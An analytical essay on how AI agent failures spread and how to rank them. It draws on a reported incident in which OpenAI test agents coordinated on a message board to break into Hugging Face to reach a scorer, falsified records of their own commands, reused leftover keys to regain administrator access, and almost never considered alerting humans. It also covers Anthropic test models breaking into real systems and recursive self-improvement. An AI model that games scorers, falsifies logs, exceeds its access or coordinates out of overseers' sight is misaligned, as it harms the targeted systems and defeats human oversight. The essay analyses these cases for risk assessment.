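The third doubling time is the least reliable because the first two counts cover agents that had posted, while the last covers all participants. Even so, growth clearly slowed. A forecast based on D, the doubling time, over the first three hours would have put the count at 1,200 agents after about five and a half hours. Messaging also slowed, from 1,188 messages in the first three hours to 765 in the next three.

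Later growth came partly from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July, so a doubling time for the whole period reflects both the board's spread and OpenAI's launch schedule.

The spread of cryptographic signing among the agents, a side effect of the incident, is better documented. On 13 July one agent accidentally posed as another, and an agent responded by signing its messages. The investigators list when each agent first published a key for checking its signatures. One hour after the first key, 8 agents had published one. The count reached 17 after two hours and 19 after two and a quarter hours, and the investigators found no more that day. The doubling time was 20 minutes in the first hour and 55 minutes in the second.

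An idea posted on a notice board would likely spread fast at first and soon slow down. A single post can reach every agent that checks the board, even if few have taken up the idea so far, whereas in an epidemic each new case adds to the spread. The early pace depends mostly on how often agents check the board, and the later pace on how many are left to persuade.

The attack also grew quickly. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when the first intrusion method appeared early on 11 July. More than 90% of the 533 agents active there in that period joined, about 100 of them in the busiest hour. A group that starts at 20% can double only twice before it runs out of agents to recruit, so doubling time is of little use here as a measure.

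The attackers' daily action count rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, then fell to 3,892 and 1,130 over the next two days, according to figures from Hugging Face's report that noze reproduces in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know what stopped them, but they think it was an outside process, so the fall doesn't mean that the attack was ending on its own.

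### Reproduction number and response time

R, the average number of agents that each agent directly drew in, cannot yet be estimated. Assuming that every agent after the first was drawn in by another gives 1,199/1,200, but the same calculation gives almost 1 for any single large incident, so the result is uninformative. A proper estimate requires knowing which message first drew in each agent. The investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, so someone with the transcripts could probably work out which agent drew in which, but the investigators did not publish such a record.

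An average would also not show how unequal the agents were. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from it, directly or through others.

The response time, T, depends on whose response you count. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, between 43 and 67 hours after the first working intrusion. Most of that time fell on a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

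OpenAI started shutting down the board in the early hours of 20 July, about 11 days after it opened. An alert on 27 June had already led its staff to a previous message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Faster alarms alone would therefore not have helped much, because OpenAI lost time between noticing the problem and understanding it.

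With a 31-minute doubling time and an 11-day response, the growth formula gives a number of agents more than 150 digits long. The number of agents that had a reason to join limited the damage. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them ever used the board.

### Copied, or thought of twice?

An idea spreads when one agent gets it from another. Agents can also reach the same idea independently because they face the same obstacle, in which case the obstacle is a common cause. Both happened in July, and sometimes an idea that spread between some agents was also reached independently by others.

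Agents in the same test had started another board about five hours before the main one, and the agent that founded the main board didn't know about it. At least two agents also invented personal mailboxes. One created a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever posted in it. Another came up with the idea about five hours later, apparently on its own. The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at someone else's mailbox and made one like it within minutes.

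Falsifying the records of their own commands became common among the agents only after one of them made it easy to copy, with instructions and code that others could reuse. At least three agents seem to have managed it on their own earlier, but their methods didn't spread. By the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified something, and the investigators eventually found falsification in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

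For the attack on Hugging Face, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasons agents gave in their written reasoning. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents (an agent could have several reasons). So many were probably willing to join because they shared a goal, and they all joined on the same day because of the posts.

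The impossible tasks were the clearest common cause. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI. An impossible task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

OpenAI also unintentionally ran something close to Russo's repair test. On 5 and 6 July it took the first compromised package store offline and replaced it, which erased the messages. Within about 20 hours of the restart, agents were exchanging messages again using a different method, which suggests that the earlier messages were not the only cause. Similarly, deleting a wrong fare rule from the airline's memory would not fix the problem if something kept leading the agents to write it again.

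### Which errors did the agents correct?

Feedback among agents on the board could curb failures as well as reinforce them. When one agent triggered a crash as an experiment and never came back, others warned everyone not to repeat it. Several agents also proposed theories about why their computing environments kept resetting. One theory blamed a lack of memory, but it lost support after agents reported resets without a memory shortage.

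The false belief about the scorer lasted much longer, probably because the scorer ran only after an agent had finished, when the agent could no longer report what had happened. The reset theories failed publicly within hours, while the belief about the scorer was hardly ever tested. This matters for ranking failures because an error that agents can check against events may die out even if it spreads easily at first.

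Agents were much worse at correcting bad conduct. One did refuse to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did so.

### A slower loop through training

Agents were already leaving messages in May, when one in a training run left a note in the package store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, training for the main model behind the July attack began on 11 June, when the earlier messages were still readable.

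Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and agents sometimes completed them with help from improvised communication channels. OpenAI found that the reward reinforced the use of these channels. In one of the training runs it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

This is a reinforcing loop on a scale of weeks. Messages help agents earn rewards, and those rewards make the model more likely to use messages, so its agents leave more of them. The loop also makes the July inventions harder to classify, because two agents that set up boards without contact might both have picked up the habit in training. Nobody has published how much the loop amplifies the behaviour each time round, but the flat overall rate suggests that it increased the behaviour's severity more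 than its frequency.

Some effects also outlasted the agents that caused them. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. Stopping all the earlier agents would not have prevented this.

### How reliable is the account?

OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigation could cover, agreed with the investigators on seven questions, and could redact non-public information. Nearly all the transcripts were from 7 to 13 July, so the investigation leaves out most of the build-up and the later break-ins at OpenAI itself. The investigators spent six days on site and could not run the main model. They write that they were concerned about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by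 their conclusions.

The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They can't rule out that it misled them.

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they hid known times and tried to recover them, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Their data cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The counts of agents and messages are generally more trustworthy than the explanations of why agents acted as they did.

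### Anthropic's incidents had one cause

Anthropic also found that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, but its cases look quite different. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests.

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to results quoted in a blog note by Willison (2026). One incident involved four runs that affected the same organisation, and the other two each involved a single independent run. Anthropic later counted four incidents, all in tests from the same partner with the same misconfiguration. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, found no others as serious.

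As far as anyone can tell, the four runs against one organisation had a common cause and were not a small cascade. Repeating the same test with the same mistaken connection would produce the same pattern, and Anthropic's explanation does not require any contact between runs. Correcting the connection removes the cause, whereas OpenAI had to deal with the impossible tasks, the shared store and the trained habit.

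Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That rate is hard to interpret, because only runs that were mistakenly online could have caused this kind of harm. If those were a small part of the total, the models broke out in a much larger share of them.

### Planting errors on purpose

Experiments can answer some questions that the July records can't, because the researchers know where the error started. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) gave an error to one agent in a small network running Grok 4.3. It used 36 tasks and three networks, in which each agent had two, four or five neighbours.

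On average, a third of the neighbours that saw the error adopted it, whatever the network. That gives 0.67 new errors per starting error with two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. By this measure, R rises above 1 as the network gets denser, so the error should spread to more and more agents.

In the 12 tasks that the experiment followed to the end, the error reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% when each had four or five. The error probably didn't spread further with five neighbours because the networks were too small. If nearly every agent sees the error in the first round, hardly any are left to pick it up in the second. A developer who measures R in a team of half a dozen agents therefore can't assume that a larger system would behave the same way.

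*From Spark to Fire* planted an error in the instructions of the first agent in several common workflows. In chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, the error advanced one agent at a time. The paper's model treats each mention from a different neighbour as another chance to adopt the error. If each chance is one in three, an agent that receives the error from two neighbours has a 56% chance of adopting it, and from three neighbours 70%. The Grok experiment shows no such build-up between its two denser networks, perhaps because its agents did not reconsider their decisions.

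The shape of the network can matter even with three agents. *Contagion Networks* (2026) gave three DeepSeek agents different preferences about what makes a good answer, such as clear structure or strong evidence. In a chain, the influence of a preference almost disappeared, with a final coefficient of about 0.013 over four repetitions. When every agent judged both of the others' answers, the paper reports a cascade, though that seems a strong word, since two agents ended up favouring evidence while the third favoured breaking problems into parts.

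The same paper tested 36 combinations of settings and found that systems combining different models crossed its threshold for amplification in all 36, while chains of a single model never did. A shared model can make agents miss the same errors, as earlier sections described, but mixing models to stop errors evidently doesn't guarantee that influence fades.

In these experiments, most agents either rejected the planted error or passed on less of it, but in July more than 90% of the active agents joined the attack. The July agents may have joined because the board offered something they wanted. They had an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat, whereas an agent with a solvable task has no reason to adopt a stranger's mistake. Tests that plant an arbitrary error could therefore greatly underestimate how fast a useful shortcut would spread.

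### Earlier work on feedback

Researchers had studied simpler loops before large groups of agents were common. Alexander Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, had a model write social media posts, see how engaging earlier versions were, and try again. Over several rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Nobody retrained the model, so the loop ran entirely through the text it read, as on the July message board.

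Failures can also reinforce themselves through training data. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each new version on the previous one's output. Quality fell from one generation to the next, and rare kinds of text tended to disappear first. The decline was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data.

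Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers usually keep old data. In a simple statistical model, replacing all the data each time adds the same amount of error in every generation (a loop gain of exactly 1), so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. If each generation's output is added to the existing data instead, the new error shrinks quickly, and the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's error.

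*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) is less reassuring. It reports that even a small share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible, because errors can stay within a limit and still be large enough to cancel the benefit of more data. The same loop can be harmless or serious depending on what a developer does with old data, so an assessor can't score the loop knowing only that a model trains on AI-generated text.

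### Five outages in one week

Failures may cluster without a cascade or a loop. Suppose five well-known organisations have serious computer outages in the same week. Many people would suspect a link from the timing alone, even if nobody found one.

Chance produces such clusters more often than people expect. If outages this prominent happen independently, once a week on average, the probability of five or more in a given week is about 0.4%, but the probability of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. If they happen less often, chance becomes a weaker explanation. Journalists might also report more outages once they are looking for a pattern, which would make the cluster seem larger.

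A partial common cause is also possible. The five organisations might all have been rushing to fix the same newly discovered software flaw, and a rushed fix could cause an outage. In that case, the remedy would be to test fixes more carefully.

### What companies would have to record

AI failures can seem to spread between companies when only the decision to look for them has spread. OpenAI disclosed its attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own logs. Anthropic then found three incidents of its own, the earliest from April. On a chart of disclosures, AI break-ins would seem to surge in late July.

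Reporting rules don't yet help much. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten AI incidents and compared the criteria with existing laws. California's law on advanced AI refers to harm from "a single incident", as does OpenAI's governance framework, and the law has no rule for adding related incidents together. At the peak of one case, people were using the chatbot Grok to make about 6,700 fake sexual images an hour without the consent of the people shown. The combined harm was severe, even though each image might rate as moderate harm on its own.

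European financial firms already have to combine technical incidents that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. For harms that never fully stop, they recommend that companies raise the alarm when the rate changes abnormally. This comes close to ranking by acceleration, but it works only if companies count the same things. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, use different categories in their published figures on psychological harm to users.

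To compare growth across companies, someone would need at least these details for each incident:

- when each failure happened, as well as when someone discovered it
- how many agents were running, for how long, and how many could have failed in this way
- which earlier failure, if any, led to each new one
- which models, tools and suppliers the failing systems shared
- when staff first got an alert, when they understood it, and when the failure stopped growing

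Companies would also have to report failures that led to nothing and errors that agents corrected. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures a recovery rate and an amplification factor in experiments on chains of two to seven agents, and companies could log both.

Even with perfect records, small numbers of incidents would make it hard to tell whether the rate is rising. Suppose the industry has four serious agent incidents one year and eight the next. If the true rate had stayed the same, at least eight of the twelve would still fall in the second year by chance about one time in five. And if three times as many agents were running in the second year, the number of incidents per agent would have fallen by a third.

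## How strong is the loop when AI improves AI?

There are no incident records for the feedback loop that AI developers discuss most. AI systems already help build their successors. If better systems do more research that produces still better systems, progress could keep speeding up. In economists' standard model of this loop, the predictions depend mostly on one number, r. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

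### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the original model in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a version of it to a future in which AI does all AI research and the supply of chips stays fixed:

1. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. Research raises it.
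2. Improvements get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first.
3. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles.
4. Each doubling of efficiency therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
5. Doubling efficiency also lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips, so research goes twice as fast.
6. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

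Suppose a company starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. In Eth and Davidson's first example, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The first doubling takes two months and lets the company run two researchers, which need three months to write the next six papers. Four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows down, and r is about 0.6.

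In the second example, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and r is about 1.7. These times add up to eight months, at which point progress in the model becomes infinite. In reality, r would have to fall as the software approached the physical limits of the chips, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

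Software with an r below 1 keeps improving, though more and more slowly, whereas a failure with a loop gain below 1 levels off.

If the first doubling takes a month, the formula in step 6 gives these results:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Doublings after 3 months | Doublings after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 35% longer | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| **0.9** | 8% longer | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| **1.1** | 6% shorter | 3.2 | 21 |
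| **3** | 37% shorter | No limit after 2.7 months | No limit |

An r of 0.9 would be hard to tell from an r of 1.1 after three months. After a year, software would be about 400 times as efficient with an r of 0.9 and about two million times as efficient with an r of 1.1.

The starting speed can matter more than whether r is above or below 1. With an r of 0.9 and a first doubling that takes three days, efficiency doubles about 30 times in the first year. With an r of 1.1 and a first doubling that takes six months, it doubles only twice. Ranking these loops only by whether they are "explosive" (r above 1) would put the slower one first, at least for that year.

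### What research records say about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| **Image recognition** | 1.4 |
| **Learning by trial and error** (data needed) | 1.6 |
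| **Computer chess** | 0.8 |
| **Linear programming** | 1.1 |
| **Logic problem solvers** | 3.5 |
| **Algorithms in general** | About 4 |

The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI. Epoch measured research effort by counting the people who published on the subject, and estimated r at 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile). The estimate in the last row is much rougher. It divides a 28% yearly gain in efficiency by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

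Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Improvements made after a model's main training and new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure might each double r. Their best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4. The adjustments are reasonable, but they rest on judgement much more than the image recognition figure does. The range for that figure also includes 1.

Counting people also biases the estimate of r, because researchers got far more computing power over the same years. If some of the progress came from the extra chips, the method wrongly attributes it to the people, and r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

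In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that the combined effort from people and experimental computing roughly triples each year. They also use an estimate that efficiency triples each year, which gives an r of 1, the threshold value.

That result depends heavily on which efficiency estimate they choose. Cunningham and colleagues list several others, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) provides one more, of about sixfold a year. If research effort triples each year, they imply these values:

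| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| **1.5-fold** (small models) | 0.4 |
| **2.5-fold** (the largest models) | 0.8 |
| **3-fold** (main training only) | 1.0 |
| **3.5-fold** (all of development) | 1.1 |
| **6-fold** (from benchmark scores) | 1.6 |
| **10-fold** (all of development) | 2.1 |

These estimates measure somewhat different things, so the table isn't a probability distribution. But estimates of past progress alone differ enough that r could be above or below 1.

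### Does limited computing power break the loop?

AI researchers need chips both to run the AI systems that think up experiments and to run the experiments themselves. With a fixed number of chips, a company could have millions of ideas and no way to test most of them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, the group that published Eth and Davidson's analysis, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion.

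The seriousness of the objection depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose thinking and experiments start out equally important, and the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold while experimental computing stays the same. With a σ of 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. With a σ of 0.5 it less than doubles, and with a σ of 0 it doesn't rise at all.

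In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily computing and labour can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first of their two models, computing and labour were good substitutes. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the best models, σ was about 0. The same data can therefore support an explosion or nearly rule one out, depending on whether useful experiments have to be near the size of the best models.

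Eth and Davidson have several replies to the objection. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Companies can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers with plenty of time could also catch mistakes before experiments start and stop hopeless ones early.

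The first two replies fail if small experiments don't reveal what works in large models. Josephson treats this as a crux of the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless until a company had enough chips to use them. More hopefully, they also suggest that developers found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models, and might look for different ones if their supply of chips were fixed.

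In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Eth and Davidson had written in March 2025 that the most powerful systems were already close to 10^26. Models have therefore become far more capable without much larger training runs.

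This is evidence against the idea that better algorithms always need bigger training runs, but it is much weaker evidence about how much computing power experiments need. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

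Tasks that AI can't do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. It uses a value of 0.61 for how easily one task can replace another. At that value, AI that can do half the tasks raises research output at most sixfold, however cheap it becomes, while AI that can do 90% of them could raise it more than 300-fold. The model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, so these ceilings are probably too high.

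### How well do models choose experiments?

If experiments are scarce, a researcher who chooses them well is as useful as having more chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data.

The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt got 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. A model that took 20 hours to match the expert's 40-hour result scored 2.

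Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it would need about 17 hours to match 40 hours of the expert's experiments. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human. The best models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how much computing they used, has improved more slowly. It has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be correct because results improve slowly late in an attempt, when a slightly better result may be worth many hours of experiments. The faster trend is more relevant if experiments are the bottleneck, but it doesn't mean that research itself is getting twice as good every three months.

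The problems were also unusually tidy, with quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested lost about half or more of their advantage, though with so few problems this could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the solutions that models submitted. Most of the stronger ones combined or adapted known methods, and none contained an invented component.

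Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the papers that human researchers went on to publish. The proposals often matched the papers' problems and motivations, but matched their concrete methods much less often. *IdeaTaste* concludes that the agents fall well short of human communities, although disagreeing with human researchers isn't necessarily a mistake.

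When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the estimated chance that better research taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues and that the ability to choose problems improves just as quickly. The result is most useful for showing how much a single new benchmark can change such forecasts.

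### How strong is the loop today?

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so an r above 1 would not be enough for acceleration now. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by the increase in research effort from more capable AI and by the increase in capability from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, progress sustains its own acceleration.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of capability. For r to be 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached an r of 1 if switching models had made its research about 15% more productive.

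The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above the best Claude model of February 2025, when AI gave engineers little clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point, which makes the product of the three quantities about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the true figure is twofold, the product is 0.28.

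But these calculations use an r of 1. With an r of 2.1, the highest value in the earlier table, the fourfold gain gives a product of about 1.2, and the twofold gain gives 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues also expect each new point of capability to add more than the last, so the product is probably rising.

Productivity figures can also exaggerate how much AI speeds up a whole project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, such as writing code, and research, such as deciding what to try. If each is half the work and AI makes only the engineering eight times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast.

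Faster progress is also weak evidence of a strong loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The speedup roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress once without causing further speedups.

The best evidence is inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. METR got much closer access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers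 who saw that evidence were very uncertain how to interpret it.

### OpenAI's threshold for speed

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold in terms of time rather than r. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a generation of improvement in one fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The framework gives the example of a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 taking four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

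Speed is easier to check than the loop gain, r, because OpenAI can count weeks without settling the argument about experiments. Speed also matters to anyone who has to prepare for the next model, since someone with four weeks to test it has the same problem whether r is 0.9 or 1.1.

OpenAI can confirm this threshold only after the speed-up has lasted for several months. If "several months" means three, about three fast generations would have passed by then, which would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace. To get an earlier warning, OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, but that test is much vaguer. OpenAI would also have to decide how much of any speed-up came from the model and how much from extra chips or staff, which is the kind of question METR found hard to answer.

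OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree on limits and not pass one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay under the limit and still make its models much better at AI research.

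### Can a developer rank a loop that may or may not run away?

One answer is that r is too uncertain to use in a ranking. If the first doubling takes a month, an r of 0.8 makes software about 100 times as efficient after a year, while an r of 1.4 gives infinite growth in under six months. Epoch's range for image recognition includes both values. An assessor can't sensibly average these results, and two competent assessors could put the same loop at opposite ends of a ranking.

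The other answer is that uncertainty about r is itself a reason to prioritize the loop. If r might be well above 1, a developer who waits for a precise estimate may get it only after progress has sped up. Preparing for an acceleration that never comes wastes some money and time, but failing to prepare for one that does come could leave nobody able to respond.

The second argument is stronger, but if uncertainty alone were enough, most AI failures would move to the top, because nobody knows their loop gain. This loop is different because some data, however rough, put r above 1, and because its consequences would reach almost everything else a developer worries about. Even so, this supports urgent measurement and preparation more than it supports a particular number in a risk register.

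For a ranking, it is more useful to ask how much AI progress could happen in the time people need to respond. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures rest on guesses about the starting speed, the physical limits and r. But a developer can plan around them, and they don't change abruptly when r crosses 1.

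### Faster progress is not itself a harm

A model that improves quickly may do no harm, and it might cure diseases sooner. The loop is dangerous mainly because it leaves less time to guard against other failures. Suppose a company needs six months to build a safeguard against a new kind of cyberattack. In that time, OpenAI's models would advance by a little over one generation at their 2024 pace, but by more than six at the Critical pace. At the faster pace, the safeguard might be obsolete before the company could use it.

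Listing the loop as a separate failure mode with its own severity would therefore double-count harm that belongs in the ratings of those other failures.

The loop probably wouldn't affect all AI failures equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to speed up first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, and more slowly elsewhere. If they are right, developers would have less time to prepare for cyberattacks first, and only later for dangers that depend on slow laboratory work.

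AI could also speed up the response by helping to design safeguards, but there is some evidence that this help may lag behind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The test had only 92 pairs, and newer models may do better. But if AI learns to improve AI faster than it learns to judge safety research, the time people have to respond will shrink faster than the time they need.

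## What changes when the same failures are ranked in different ways?

A company can nearly reverse its priorities by changing how it ranks failures, even if its information about them stays the same. Four invented failures show how this happens. All of them concern one company that runs AI agents:

- **A, the mistaken payment:** an agent sends $10 million to the wrong account. The loss is immediate and doesn't grow.
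- **B, the copied rule:** an agent adopts a faulty refund rule, and other agents copy it from one another.
- **C, the fading checks:** staff gradually stop checking the agents' work, so more costly mistakes get through. Fewer people then know how to check, and the company relies on the agents even more.
- **D, the runaway copies:** an agent keeps launching copies of itself. The computing bill doubles every minute until it reaches a spending limit of $0.2 million.

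| | Chance of starting this year | First loss | Doubling time (D) | Response time (T) | Most it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: mistaken payment** | 50% | $10m | No growth | Makes no difference | $10m |
| **B: copied rule** | 5% | $0.1m | 2 hours | 24 hours | $1bn |
| **C: fading checks** | 30% | $10m | 1 year | 7 years | $5bn |
| **D: runaway copies** | 50% | $100 | 1 minute | 1 hour | $0.2m |

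The expected loss is the chance that a failure starts times its total cost when it stops growing. For a growing failure, that cost is the first loss × 2^(T/D), up to the maximum in the last column. B's loss doubles 12 times in 24 hours, from $0.1 million to about $410 million, and a 5% chance of that gives an expected loss of about $20 million. C's loss doubles seven times and reaches $1.28 billion, for an expected loss of $384 million. D hits its spending limit after 11 minutes, so its expected loss is only $0.1 million, compared with $5 million for A.

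For the matrix, suppose the company uses the small table that rated the airline's failures. It calls a failure likely at 40% or more, possible from 10% to 40%, and unlikely below 10%. Harm is minor below $1 million, serious from there to $100 million, and severe above that. The methods then give these orders:

| Method | Order, highest priority first |
|---|---|
| **Matrix, using the first loss** | A (high), then C and D (medium), then B (low) |
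| **Matrix, using the final loss** | A and C (high), then B and D (medium) |
| **Speed alone** (shortest doubling time) | D, B, C, A |
| **Expected loss** | C, B, A, D |

An assessor who considers only the first loss puts B last, although B has the second-highest expected loss. Estimating the final loss corrects that mistake, but the matrix still ties A with C and B with D, even though C's expected loss is 77 times A's and B's is about 200 times D's. A company with money for one fix couldn't use the matrix to choose between A and C.

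Ranking by speed alone is worse, because it puts D first although D can cost at most $0.2 million. D does deserve some concern, since nobody could stop it by hand in 11 minutes and the company depends entirely on the spending limit. If the limit failed one time in a hundred and the bill then reached $100 million, D's expected loss would rise sixfold, to $0.6 million. That is a good reason to test the limit, but D would still rank last.

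Expected loss gives the most sensible order of the four methods, but it measures average cost and the example counts only money, so the comparison favours it. Expected loss also treats each dollar lost the same, however large the total loss. A company with $300 million in reserves would survive A but probably not B, so it might reasonably care about B much more than the fourfold difference in expected loss suggests.

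### How firm is B's place?

B's position depends heavily on two numbers that a matrix never asks for:

| Change to B | Final loss | Expected loss | B's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $410m | $20m | Second |
| **10% chance of starting** | $410m | $41m | Second |
| **3-hour doubling time** | $26m | $1.3m | Third |
| **12-hour response** | $6.4m | $0.32m | Third |
| **3-hour doubling time and 12-hour response** | $1.6m | $0.08m | Last |

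Doubling the likelihood doubles the expected loss, but halving the response time cuts it by a factor of 64. B drops below A once the company can respond in less than about 20 hours. An assessor with one afternoon for B should therefore probably spend it on the response time rather than on whether the likelihood is 5% or 10%.

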